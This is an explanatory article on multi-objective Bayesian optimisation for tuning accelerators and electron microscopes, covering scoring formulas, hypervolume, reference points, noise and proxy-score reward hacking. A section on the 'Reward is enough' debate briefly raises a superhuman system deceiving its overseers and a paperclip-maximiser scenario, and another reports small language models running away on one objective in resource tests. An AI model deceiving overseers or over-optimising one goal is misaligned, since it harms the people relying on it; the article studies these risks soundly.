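*Multi-objective and multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization of laser-plasma acceleration* (Irshad, Karsch and Döpp, 2022) shows how much a result can depend on the formula used to combine the scores, even when all the candidate formulas look sensible. A laser-plasma accelerator fires an intense laser pulse into a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. The pulse creates a wave, and electrons caught in it gain a great deal of energy over a short distance. Irshad and colleagues simulated such a machine and used an automated search to adjust the plasma's density, the laser's focal point, and the lengths of the two ramps over which the density rises and falls.

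Charge, which measures the number of electrons delivered, is an obvious proxy for a good beam. But energy is limited, so a search that maximises charge alone tends to lower the beam's energy. Irshad and colleagues call this an unintended result for almost any use of an accelerator. They infer the drop from energy conservation and did not include charge alone among the formulas they compared.

Their stated goal was a beam with a lot of charge and a narrow spread of energies around 300 MeV (million electronvolts). They wrote five formulas for it, all to be maximised:

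- O₁ = √Q / [((mean − 300)² + 1) × standard deviation]
- O₂ = √Q / [(|median − 300| + 1) × median absolute deviation]
- O₂ₐ is O₂ with Q² in place of √Q
- O₂ᵦ is O₂ with Q³ in place of √Q
- O₃ = 2Qᵢₙ − Q

Q is the total charge, and Qᵢₙ is the charge between 250 and 350 MeV. The mean, the median and the two measures of spread describe the energies in the beam. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median, and a few stray electrons hardly affect it.

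The first four formulas are weighted products, with negative exponents on the quantities that should be small. O₃ is a weighted sum that simplifies to the charge inside the window minus the charge outside it. Without the added 1 in the other formulas, a beam with a mean energy of exactly 300 MeV would score infinity, however little charge it carried. Irshad and colleagues suggest that it can be better to avoid division, as O₃ does.

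They ran the search five times for each formula, each time from five random starting points, and stopped it at 150 iterations or 50 hours of GPU time. To save time, the search could use rough simulations, which took minutes, instead of detailed ones, which took about an hour. They also ran a multi-objective search with the same algorithm and limits but three separate scores: charge, standard deviation, and distance of the mean energy from 300 MeV. Hypervolume, the size of the region of score space that the solutions dominate, guided this search.

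The formulas led to visibly different beams. O₁ uses a mean and a standard deviation, which outliers strongly affect, so its beam had hardly any stray electrons at high or low energy. O₂ uses medians, and its beam had a long tail of high-energy electrons that pulled the mean above 300 MeV while the median stayed close to that value. O₃ gave a much higher peak of charge and an even shorter tail. Raising the exponent on charge from ½ to 2 and then 3 increased the total charge, as expected. It also sharpened the peak in the energy spectrum, although the change did not reward that.

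Irshad and colleagues considered the beam from Q³ the best of the three O₂ versions, but they could not have known this beforehand. Cubing charge improved the beam here, whereas cubing contrast in the microscope example was enough to bring back the blurred picture. So no exponent is safe to recommend in general, and an operator who relies on a formula ends up spending many runs tuning the formula instead of the machine.

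The multi-objective search did about as well as the searches dedicated to a single objective. Irshad and colleagues applied O₁ and O₂ to its results afterwards and picked the best beam for each. The best beam on O₁ scored about 40% higher than the one from the search that had maximised O₁ directly, probably because the dedicated search hadn't found its best setting within the budget. The best beam on O₂ reached 90% of the dedicated search's score. The comparison uses one representative multi-objective run and gives no figures for how much the five repeats varied, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the two approaches perform comparably.

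A high score on O₁ did not guarantee the intended beam, however. In the beam that scored 40% higher, the electrons were most concentrated at 230 MeV, 70 MeV below the target. For O₂ the peak was at 272 MeV. A large bunch of electrons weakens the wave that accelerates it, an effect called beam loading, and this skews the energies so that the peak is far from the mean and the median. Splitting the formula into three separate objectives did not correct the problem, because they also measured closeness to the target by the mean.

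But the multi-objective search made the flaw quick to repair. Irshad and colleagues fitted a new statistical model to their existing simulations to predict the peak energy. They then searched for beams that peaked at 250, 275 and 300 MeV, and found suitable ones either immediately or after one or two more iterations. A search on a single formula also produces data, but most of it is likely to be close to the beam that scores best on that formula, which makes it less useful for finding a different kind of beam.

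The front also showed a trade-off between charge and energy accuracy, because the beam's energy moved away from the target above about 500 picocoulombs. Irshad and colleagues think a formula such as O₃, with a well-chosen window, can compete with separate objectives on a machine that operators already understand well. The advantage of separate objectives is greatest on a new machine, where nobody yet knows which formula is right.

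### Whether a single number can be enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about whether a single number can ever be an adequate reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and wrote that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk and time. They regarded multi-objective learning as suited to specific applications, and thought a solution to the general problem would also cover these special cases.

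Vamplew and colleagues replied that a list of rewards is the more general case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They also raised the geometric objection that a linear weighting cannot reach some of the best trade-offs.

The geometric objection is correct about weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out all scalar rewards. The product and the minimum also produce one number, and both rank setting 2 first. Showing that no single number will work requires a preference that no formula can express, and Vamplew and colleagues give strict priority order as an example. If the scores can take any value on a continuous scale, each level of contrast would need its own separate interval on the number line to hold all the levels of lattice visibility. Every interval contains a fraction, and there are fewer fractions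 than levels of contrast, so the intervals can't all fit. This problem doesn't arise for a finite list of settings. The formula 1,000 × contrast + lattice visibility ranks the four microscope settings in strict priority order.

Time adds a difficulty that doesn't appear in the microscope example. Reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step, so the designer has to turn a rule about totals into rewards for single steps. Suppose the designer wants a robot to clean both the kitchen and the attic, maximising the product of the two amounts cleaned. The robot cleans one unit of kitchen in the first hour and one unit of attic in the second. The product of the totals is 1, but the product within each hour is 0, so hourly rewards based on the product would add up to 0. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, which helps to explain its popularity.

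The designer can fix this by rewarding the increase in the product of the running totals, which is 0 after the first hour and 1 after the second. The reward is still a single number, but it now depends on what the robot has done before, so the program must also observe the running totals. A scalar reward that uses this history can express most of the trade-offs people are likely to want, though Vamplew and colleagues are right that a fixed weighting of the present scores cannot.

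Their practical arguments seem stronger. A program that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their minds about the trade-off, which it couldn't do if it had only observed the combined number. Separate scores also make a bad decision easier to explain, because an overseer can see which objective was sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues want designers to use this information to review and adjust the design repeatedly, since they don't expect anyone to specify the rewards correctly at the first attempt. The accelerator study is a small example, in which the mistake about peak energy was discovered only after the search but was quick to correct because the scores were separate and the simulations had been stored.

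They also raise a safety concern. Silver and co-authors had imagined a system rewarded for each round pebble it collects, which might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They think a system with several explicit objectives would be more transparent, but concede that a superhuman system might still be unmanageable, because it might deceive its overseers or reason in ways humans can't follow.

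Both sides can appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, safety and company. This suggests that maximising one quantity can produce a system with many objectives, which is close to what Silver and co-authors claimed. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a program might develop internal rewards in a similar way, but argue that designers who know which objectives matter would do better to build them in than to wait for the program to develop them.

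### Objectives that saturate

A weighted sum allows a large surplus on one objective to offset a serious shortfall on another. One remedy is to let each objective saturate, so that beyond some point more of it adds little or nothing to the score. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, takes two versions of this from biology and economics. For bounded needs such as food and water, the score is highest within a target range and falls on either side of it, as in *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps its internal state steady. For open-ended goals such as money, each extra unit adds less to the score than the one before.

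Economists call two goods perfect substitutes if one can always replace the other at a fixed rate, and a weighted sum is the correct rule for them. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, because an extra left shoe is worthless without a right shoe to match, and the correct rule for perfect complements is the minimum. Rules with diminishing returns lie between these extremes.

If the laboratory applies saturation to the microscope settings by capping each score at 0.50 and then adds the scores, setting 2 gets 1.00 and each extreme gets 0.60. Any cap between 0.40 and 0.95 leads to the same choice, so the laboratory wouldn't need to set it precisely. Taking logarithms before adding also selects setting 2, because the sum of the logarithms ranks settings in the same order as the product of their scores. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective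 Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, had earlier proposed a softened form of the minimum based on loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

Pihlakas wants stronger protection for safety than diminishing returns provide. Some safety objectives could carry a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the violation, so that gains elsewhere can offset small violations but not large ones. Another option, which Pihlakas credits to Vamplew and others, is a form of priority order that first brings the safety scores up to a set level and then maximises performance. Unlike in plain priority order, raising safety scores beyond that level earns no further credit, so the other objectives have a real influence.

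A saturating formula protects the result only if the system learns to maximise it. Pihlakas tested standard reinforcement-learning programs in small grid worlds, training each for about a million steps. In a world where more food was always better, the programs using DQN, a common learning method, averaged about 19.9, the same as a set of hand-written rules. In another world, both too little and too much food were penalised, and the layout changed between episodes. The reward there was correct, and the hand-written rules scored 8.2, which showed that a good strategy existed. But every learning program scored between −90 and −93, about the same as random actions (−90.75).

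Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, ran similar tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models that are now several generations old. The simulations used only text and numbers, without a map. At each step, the model received the history so far, including a separate reward for each objective but no combined score, and replied with the amounts to consume. They ran each model for ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

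One task had two independent levels to keep near a target of 100, while random changes pushed them up and down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed and lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target whenever a level was more than 10 away. The other main task used diminishing returns. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two running totals, A and B, which started at 110 and 120. Its reward for each was

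log₁.₀₁(new total) − log₁.₀₁(old total),

which is a payment for the increase in a saturating score, the same device that would have solved the cleaning robot's problem. A further penalty applied when the totals drifted apart.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to control. They often started well with two levels but then drifted. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one resource, up to 325 units in a step, and finished 10,978 above the target. Near the end it was earning about 325 points a step for consumption and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

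On the task with diminishing returns, one Claude 3.5 Haiku run ended up giving all 10 units to A at every step, finishing with totals of 1,076 for A and 154 for B. The logarithmic rewards from that run add up to about 254, while an even split would have earned about 337. On the last step alone, the imbalance penalty was 460, and another 10 units of A were worth 0.9 points when 10 units of B would have been worth 6.3.

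Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate types of failure, and they report no overall failure rate. Some trials went well throughout. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved the results, but one GPT-4o mini run with the hint still finished at 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest in a post about the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that the way developers train language models may be responsible. If training adds up rewards linearly, a model may learn that concentrating on one objective is often good enough. They propose training with saturating rewards instead but have not tested this. They also hypothesise that the models simply copied their own recent actions, which would turn a few lopsided choices into a permanent pattern.

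The numbers are evidence against the simplest version of the linear explanation, because even under a plain sum of the displayed rewards, the runaway consumption gained 325 points and lost 110,000. The models were therefore not maximising any reasonable combination of the scores they were shown, saturating or not. A search program that computes the formula and compares the results wouldn't make this mistake, so the experiments are weak evidence against using saturating objectives on a microscope. They matter more where a language model reads the scores and makes the decisions itself, because the model may not follow even a well-designed rule.

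## Searching for the front with few measurements

Before a laboratory can choose from a Pareto front, it has to find the front, usually with few measurements. Evolutionary algorithms, which breed new settings from the best members of a large population, can do this, but they need far more data than Bayesian optimisation. Roussel and colleagues compared the methods on a fast computer model of an electron source with six inputs and seven objectives. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation needed 500 measurements to reach a result that NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm, needed about 17,500 to match.

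### The search step by step

The search begins with *seed points*, a handful of settings picked at random to give the program some data. Roussel and colleagues used 20 seed points for the electron source. Let x stand for a setting and f(x) for its list of scores, one per objective.

The program then fits one Gaussian process to each objective. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts the score at any untested setting and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. It assumes that similar settings get similar scores, and a formula called the kernel determines how quickly the similarity fades. A common kernel is

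k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²),

where s is the typical size of the variation and l is the distance over which scores change. Pratiush, Houston and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope*, give the resulting prediction for an untested setting x as a normal distribution with

mean μ(x) = kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹z and variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k.

Here z lists the measured scores on one objective, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured settings, k holds those between x and each measured setting, ν is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

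Suppose the program has measured one setting, without noise, and found a score of 1, and s and l are both 1. At a distance of 1 from that setting, the model predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3, it predicts 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, because the measurement has almost no influence there and the model returns to its default of zero. Roussel and colleagues change this default to a deliberately bad score, so that a region doesn't look promising just because nobody has measured it.

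The next step needs a single number for the quality of a whole set of solutions, and hypervolume provides it. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Draw a rectangle from a chosen reference point r to each solution, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together. For a set of solutions P,

HV(P) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, y], for all y in P.

The *hypervolume improvement* of a new solution y is the volume it would add:

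HVI(y) = HV(P ∪ {y}) − HV(P).

A dominated solution adds nothing, because its box lies inside another one.

The program doesn't know a setting's scores before measuring it, so it averages the improvement over the scores that the Gaussian processes consider possible. This average is the *expected hypervolume improvement*:

EHVI(x) = E[HVI(f(x))].

*Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) estimates the expected improvement in hypervolume by drawing many sets of possible scores from the models and averaging the volume each set would add.

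Averaging lets an uncertain setting rank as high as a safe one. Suppose the search has found settings 1 and 3 from the microscope example, and the reference point is (0, 0). A candidate that will certainly score 0.40 on both contrast and lattice visibility would add 0.09. A candidate that is equally likely to match setting 2 (0.55 and 0.50) or be useless would add 0.18 half the time, which also averages 0.09.

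The next measurement is the setting with the highest expected improvement:

x_next = arg max EHVI(x).

The program measures there, refits the models and repeats. It stops after a fixed number of measurements T, or when the hypervolume levels off, meaning that the last few measurements together added less than a small amount ε. In *The Power of the Pareto Front*, Liu and Kalinin judged afterwards that about 10 steps after the seed points were typically enough. Levelling off shows only that the search has stopped finding better scores, and it happens even when those scores are bad proxies.

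### Where the reference point goes

The hypervolume of the four microscope settings, measured from (0, 0), is the total area of three vertical strips: 0.10 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.37. The table shows how much hypervolume each undominated setting adds to the other two, for several reference points. It omits setting 4, which adds nothing as long as setting 2 is in the set.

| Reference point (contrast, lattice visibility) | Setting 1 adds | Setting 2 adds | Setting 3 adds |
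|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.495 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| (0.20, 0.20) | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), the compromise alone covers about four times as much area as either extreme does. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) changes no scores, but each extreme then covers more than twice as much as the compromise. The compromise, setting 2, has a neighbour on both sides, so the area it alone covers stays the same when the reference point moves further away. Each extreme has a neighbour on only one side, so its area extends to the reference point on the other side and grows as that point moves away. The choice of reference point therefore determines whether the search gains more from balanced or extreme settings.

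*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) has a similar example in which lower scores are better. One set contains two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains four compromises spread evenly between them. From a reference point of (11, 11), the extremes cover an area of 96 and the compromises 94. Moving the reference point to (6, 6) reverses the order, with 11 for the extremes and 19 for the compromises. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) notes the same effect with three objectives, where replacing an inner solution with one on the boundary can increase the total when the reference point is too low.

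According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common approach is to put the reference point slightly below the *nadir point*, which combines the worst score on each objective among the solutions on the front. In the microscope example the nadir point is (0.10, 0.10), and a reference point just below it makes the extremes almost worthless. But the front isn't known before the search, and an estimate from a few poor seed points could easily be too low, which would push the search towards the extremes.

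In the last row of the table, the reference point serves as a minimum standard. A solution that falls below it on any objective adds no volume, so if a laboratory sets it at the lowest acceptable scores, the search gains nothing from the blurred picture. Roussel and colleagues advise the opposite, a reference point so low that every expected measurement exceeds it. This suits an operator who wants to see the whole front, but it also rewards degenerate extremes. Using a minimum standard requires someone to know the right value, because if it is too strict, almost every candidate has an expected improvement near zero and the search has little to guide it.

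### Weights that work backwards

An operator who wants more of one reward can move that reward's reference value or multiply the reward by a weight, but either change can produce less of that reward instead.

In the supplement to their study, Liu and Kalinin tried changing the reference point and the weights with two artificial rewards, starting from 50 random points. With the reference point on the diagonal, the program recommended a setting midway between the best settings for the two rewards. When they lowered the reference value for the first reward, the recommendation moved away from that reward's best setting. Multiplying the first reward by a weight above 1 had the same effect. They concluded that a larger weight suppresses a reward, and that an operator should raise a reward's reference value to favour it.

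The main text seems to use weights in the opposite sense. After a run on water droplets, Liu and Kalinin changed the weights and took new scans. They report that setting the weight on agreement between scan lines to 0.5 made the agreement significantly worse, while setting it to 1.5 pressed the probe closer and improved the agreement slightly. They also write that operators can choose which aspect of a scan to improve by adjusting its weight, which suggests that a larger weight helps.

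In the third row of the table, only the reference value for contrast is lower. Setting 3, which has the worst contrast, now adds more because its rectangle stretches further along the contrast axis. The other two settings add the same as before.

The effect of a weight depends on the sign of the reference value. If the program multiplies a score c by w and leaves the reference value r where it was, the distance between them becomes

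wc − r = w(c − r/w).

The factor w in front multiplies every volume equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the weight also in effect moves the reference value from r to r/w. If r is positive, a weight above 1 lowers the reference value and gives the reward less influence on the ranking. If r is negative, the same weight raises the reference value towards zero and gives the reward more influence, and if r is zero, the weight has no effect.

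For example, take the reference point (−1, −1) and double the contrast scores. Setting 1, which has the highest contrast, now adds 0.99 and setting 3 adds 0.60, so the weight has favoured contrast. Now suppose every original contrast score had been 2 units higher and the reference value for contrast had been 1. Before doubling, each setting would add the same amount as it did with the original scores and the reference point (−1, −1). After doubling, setting 3 adds 1.60 and setting 1 adds 0.99, so the same weight has suppressed contrast.

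The sign of the reference value may explain why the two passages differ. The probe's real rewards are all −1 or lower, because each is minus the logarithm of a number at least e. Their reference values are therefore negative, and a weight above 1 should favour a reward, as the main text implies. The same should hold if the program recalculates the reference value at a fixed distance below the weighted reward's maximum. The artificial rewards take both positive and negative values, so their reference value could have been positive, which would produce the result in the supplement. But the supplement's description of the test doesn't give the coordinates of the reference point, so this explanation is a conjecture.

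The scans on droplets are also weak evidence about the direction. The supplement lists five combinations of settings that appear to come from these scans. Across these five, the drive amplitude varied by less than 0.3 nanometres, and the setpoint stayed between 84.9% and 87.9% of the free vibration. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on the phase reward both raised the setpoint above its default.

Both the test and the geometry indicate that raising a reference value favours its reward, so this conclusion is safer than the one about weights. For weights, an operator should check the direction of the effect on the instrument in use. The program can do this without new measurements by refitting its models to the stored data with one weight changed and showing which predicted scores rise.

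### Putting limits into the search

An operator can also tell the search directly which results are unacceptable. Roussel and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, and they lead to different results. One is to set the expected improvement to zero outside a chosen region of scores, while still trying to improve every objective inside it. The other is to stop treating one quantity as an objective and make it a constraint. The program fits a model to that quantity, g(x), and multiplies the value of each candidate by the probability that it meets the limit h:

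new value = old value × Pr[g(x) ≤ h].

They tried both methods on the electron source, with a limit of 0.52 MeV on the beam's energy spread. With the first method, almost no measurement exceeded the limit, but the program kept reducing the spread even when it was already acceptable. With the constraint, the program let the spread rise to the limit, which allowed it to improve other properties of the beam. It also took more measurements that exceeded the limit, because it needed data on both sides to locate the boundary.

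A learned constraint is therefore acceptable when breaking it only leaves the beam too spread out. If a limit protects the equipment, an operator has to set it before the search begins, as Liu and Kalinin did for the tapping probe.

### Lucky measurements

The standard form of expected hypervolume improvement assumes that measured scores are exact, so a noisy score can put a bad setting on the front. Setting 2 dominates setting 4, whose true scores are both 0.40. If noise raises setting 4's measured contrast to 0.60, setting 2 no longer appears to dominate it. The program then treats this lucky result as progress and may use later measurements to try to improve on it.

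*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) shows how noise can mislead the search, using an artificial problem where the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range. The standard search wasted measurements on noise and found a front whose points were clumped in a few places. Replacing each measured score with the model's average prediction also left clumps.

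Their remedy accounts for uncertainty about which measured settings are really on the front. The program draws a possible set of true scores for all the settings measured so far, finds the front for that draw, and calculates how much a candidate would add to it. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results. A setting that was on the front only by luck is not on the front in many draws, so it has less influence on the choice of the next measurement. Liu and Kalinin used this version for the tapping probe, and also averaged each reward over five neighbouring scan lines.

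Daulton and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems, a controller for video streaming, and the design of a car frame. It beat all the rival methods, and in a separate test it remained the best with noise of up to 30% of each objective's range. Earlier researchers had found no benefit from accounting for noise, and some had recommended ignoring it. The method's advantage was often small, however. When the program took one measurement at a time, the version that used average predictions did almost as well, and on some problems so did the standard search.

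Correcting for noise doesn't remove a reward hack. The blurred picture has high contrast in every measurement, so it stays on the front in every draw.

### Too many objectives

Adding objectives until every known failure lowers at least one score also has the drawback that dominance removes fewer solutions. A solution dominates its rival only if it is at least as good on every objective, and each new objective is another chance for it to fall short.

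For random points with independent scores, the expected number of undominated points is easy to calculate. With one objective there is a single best point. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) contains the results needed to add objectives one at a time. If Mᵢ(d) is the expected number of undominated points among i points with d objectives, then

Mₙ(d + 1) = M₁(d)/1 + M₂(d)/2 + … + Mₙ(d)/n.

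Of 100 random points, about 5 are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three, 44 with five and 73 with seven. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, find that dominance stops ruling out any of n random points at around 2.9 × ln n objectives. For 100 points that is about 13 objectives, at which only about one point is still dominated.

Real objectives are rarely independent, and scores that rise and fall together leave fewer points undominated than scores that conflict. But the calculation matches what Roussel and colleagues saw with seven objectives, where a large majority of the measurements they plotted were on the front. They also needed 100 to 200 measurements to map that front even roughly, more than the tapping probe's entire budget of 60.

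Having many objectives weakens the guard against reward hacking, because a useless image can stay on the Pareto front thanks to a small advantage on an unimportant objective. A laboratory can reduce the problem by turning objectives with a known acceptable level into constraints. Each constraint rules out images that miss the level, and exceeding the level doesn't help an image stay on the front.

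### How long each step takes

Adding objectives also makes expected hypervolume improvement slower to calculate. Daulton and colleagues note that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Roussel and colleagues reduced the work by calculating the improvement for a single, slightly optimistic prediction instead of averaging over possible scores. For scores to be maximised, this prediction is μ(x) + √β σ(x). A larger β makes the search explore more, and they used a small value, 0.01. They estimate that choosing a measurement this way adds less than five seconds for most problems.

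Adding adjustable parameters can slow the program even when there are only two objectives. Pratiush and colleagues timed each step of a search that adjusted the focus and other lens corrections on a real electron microscope. The hardware took about 4 seconds per step however many parameters the program controlled. With three parameters, the computing took about as long as the hardware. With seven, fitting the models and choosing the next settings took over 100 seconds at the peak, enough time for the microscope to make about 25 more measurements.

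If the beam damages the sample, 100 seconds of computing may be better than 25 extra exposures. If the sample is robust and session time is short, a simpler search that takes more measurements may be better because it could finish sooner. The microscope can also drift out of adjustment while the computer works. Pratiush and colleagues suggest investing in faster computing for searches with many parameters and in faster hardware for those with few.

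On some machines, changing the settings is also slow, and larger changes take longer. Roussel and colleagues therefore multiply each candidate's value by a factor that shrinks the further the candidate is from the current setting. The program can still make a large jump if the expected gain is big enough. On the electron source, this made large jumps rarer and only slightly slowed the growth of the hypervolume.

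## Picking a solution from the front

A multi-objective search ends with a front, the list of undominated settings, but an instrument can use only one setting at a time. The choice matters because some settings on the front may be useless. In work published in January 2026, Pratiush and colleagues timed each step of a search on an electron microscope and also found that the image with the highest contrast was on the front but did not show the atoms.

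### Two scores for one microscope

They used a scanning transmission electron microscope, which builds an image point by point by moving a finely focused beam across a thin sample. A lens aberration is a focusing error that stops electrons passing through different parts of the lens from meeting at a single point. Defocus spreads each atom's image into a disc, astigmatism stretches it into a streak, and coma gives it a tail.

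Modern microscopes have extra magnets to cancel these errors, but tuning them is slow. Ma, Zeltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II*, write that tuning can take an experienced user two to three hours on some instruments, and that a well-tuned state doesn't last long. A program that tunes the magnets quickly would save a lot of microscope time.

Pratiush and colleagues scored each image in two ways:

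- contrast reward = σ / μ
- lattice reward = mean of log |F(k)| over all k outside the centre

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixel brightness. F is the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into regular patterns of stripes, and k gives the spacing and direction of each pattern. The broadest patterns, which make up the overall light and shade, lie at the centre of the transform, and the finer ones, including any rows of atoms, lie further out. The lattice reward is therefore a practical measure of lattice visibility.

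They first simulated 343 combinations of the first-order settings, which control defocus and ordinary (twofold) astigmatism. They labelled five points, A to E, on the resulting Pareto front to illustrate the trade-off from one end to the other. They then tried a multi-objective Bayesian search in the simulator, and its hypervolume levelled off after about 25 iterations.

The search passed through one image with a strong regular pattern but little contrast, and another in which astigmatism had stretched the atoms into streaks. It ended at a sharp image that reportedly maximised both rewards at once. If one setting were best on both, the front would be a single point, and a search on contrast alone could have found it. The simulated search is therefore evidence that the method is fast, but not that it needs the second reward.

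The evidence for the second reward comes from a real microscope, where the program tuned seven parameters on a sample of gold nanoparticles, including defocus, twofold astigmatism, coma and threefold astigmatism. The image with the highest contrast, about 0.525, was out of focus and did not resolve the lattice. Its lattice reward was below 11.90. This likely happened because gold particles are much brighter than their background, so an image can have high contrast without resolving individual atoms. Another setting on the front had slightly less contrast but showed distinct columns of atoms.

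The lattice reward may also help with fine tuning. In further simulations of coma and threefold astigmatism, contrast changed only gradually away from the best settings, while the lattice reward had sharper ridges. A search on contrast alone would have a weaker signal to follow near the best settings, even if it never ended on a useless image.

### Why the blurred image stays on the front

A Pareto front always includes any setting that is uniquely best on one metric. Pratiush and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method prevents reward hacking, and write that the search "navigated away" from the blurred image.

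Let x be a setting with higher contrast than any other available setting. To dominate x, another setting would have to be at least as good on every objective, including contrast. Every other setting has lower contrast, so none dominates x.

The proof uses only the contrast scores, so it holds however many objectives the laboratory adds and however badly x scores on them. It also applies to both ends of the simulated front, because A and E are each best on one of the two rewards.

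The exception is when two settings tie for the highest contrast, because the one with better lattice visibility then dominates the other. Measured scores rarely tie, but capping them, as with saturating objectives, can create ties. With both microscope scores capped at 0.50, setting 1 (the blurred picture) no longer beats setting 2 (the compromise) on contrast, so setting 2 dominates all the others and is the only one left on the front. If the contrast cap is higher than 0.55, the contrast of setting 2, setting 1 is ahead on contrast again and returns to the front.

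Pratiush and colleagues used no such caps in the two rewards. They label the sharp image "the Pareto-optimal solution", but the blurred image is also Pareto-optimal. The search measured and kept both. The second reward helped by putting the sharp image on the front too, with a score that showed what the blurred image lacked. The blurred image is eliminated only when someone chooses a solution, and their conclusion leaves that choice to the operator.

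Automatically discarding both ends of the front would not be safe, because the setting that scores best on one metric can also produce the best image. Pratiush and colleagues write that the sharp image gives up a little contrast to "maximize spectral power". If they meant this literally, the sharp image is an extreme of the front, and a search on the lattice reward alone would have found it. But in other cases the image at that extreme could be useless. They warn that switching the beam off between scan lines can add regular patterns to an image, and such patterns could raise the lattice reward.

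### Would contrast alone have failed?

Pratiush and colleagues write that a search maximising contrast alone "might lock onto" the blurred state, but they report no such run on the microscope. Their data show that a blurred, high-contrast setting exists, but not how often a search on contrast alone would end there. They also call the method a "contaminant filter", though they report no trial on a contaminated sample.

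Pattison, Ribet and colleagues (2024) had mostly succeeded with a search on contrast alone. In *BEACON*, they tuned a microscope by Bayesian optimisation of σ²/μ², which is the square of the contrast reward and so ranks images in the same order. When they increased each aberration in small steps, both the score and the visible quality of the image fell. Their search then improved images of gold nanoparticles and a hafnium dioxide thin film.

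They also checked the beam itself using ptychography, which reconstructs the beam's shape from diffraction patterns. In one test on gold nanoparticles, astigmatism fell from an estimated 12 nanometres to 2. In another, coma fell from about 554 nanometres to 224. The search had therefore reduced the errors it was meant to correct, as well as raising its score.

Pattison, Pedroso and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Techniques in Automated High Resolution Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy*, had used the same score for automatic focusing. They moved the focus 100 nanometres from the best position and let the program search up to 300 nanometres in either direction. In the run they show, the program found the focus with six scans after the three starting points.

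However, BEACON depends on contrast staying tied to focus. Large changes to coma and threefold astigmatism shift the beam, so the program compares images to make sure it scores the same part of the sample each time. Pattison and colleagues found that scoring different regions made the method less reliable. Carbon that builds up under the beam also lowers the score, regardless of the lens settings. On the hafnium dioxide film, the score changes with the lens settings only while the rows of atoms are visible, and the program had difficulty finding the narrow peak in the score when the search range was too wide.

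Tuning all seven parameters at once was also hard for BEACON. After 150 iterations the images looked better, but the final settings still varied between repeated runs by more than the targets of 1 nanometre for first-order settings and 20 nanometres for second-order ones. On gold, the standard errors were about 107 nanometres for coma and 148 nanometres for threefold astigmatism. Pattison and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the parameters one at a time or in smaller groups.

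Pratiush and colleagues tuned the same number of parameters on the same kind of sample, so they were working on the harder version of the problem. A beam shift may explain their blurred image, because bringing more gold into view would raise the contrast at any focus. If so, scoring a fixed region might have solved the problem without a second reward. A control run could test this conjecture. The laboratory would start both searches from the same lens errors, give them the same number of measurements, repeat each several times, and have someone who doesn't know which search produced which image judge whether the lattice is visible.

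Another option is to use a better single score. Ma and colleagues tuned a microscope by minimising the beam's emittance, which measures how widely its electrons spread in position and angle. Emittance is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the aberrations, so it has no false minimum to trap a search. But it doesn't depend on defocus, so a beam with the lowest possible emittance can still give a blurred image, and someone has to set the focus separately. The program also can't measure emittance directly. A neural network estimates it from a shadow image of the sample, and that estimate can be wrong.

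### Choosing by minimum standards

Once a search has produced a front, the simplest way to exclude a degenerate extreme is to set a minimum score for each objective. Because the search is already finished, the operator can look at images that score above and below a proposed minimum before fixing it. On the gold sample, a minimum lattice reward of 11.90 would have excluded the blurred image.

That number may not suit the next session. If every pixel became twice as bright, σ/μ would stay the same, but the lattice reward would rise by log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms) unless the software had first corrected for brightness. A blurred image could then pass a limit that would have excluded it the day before.

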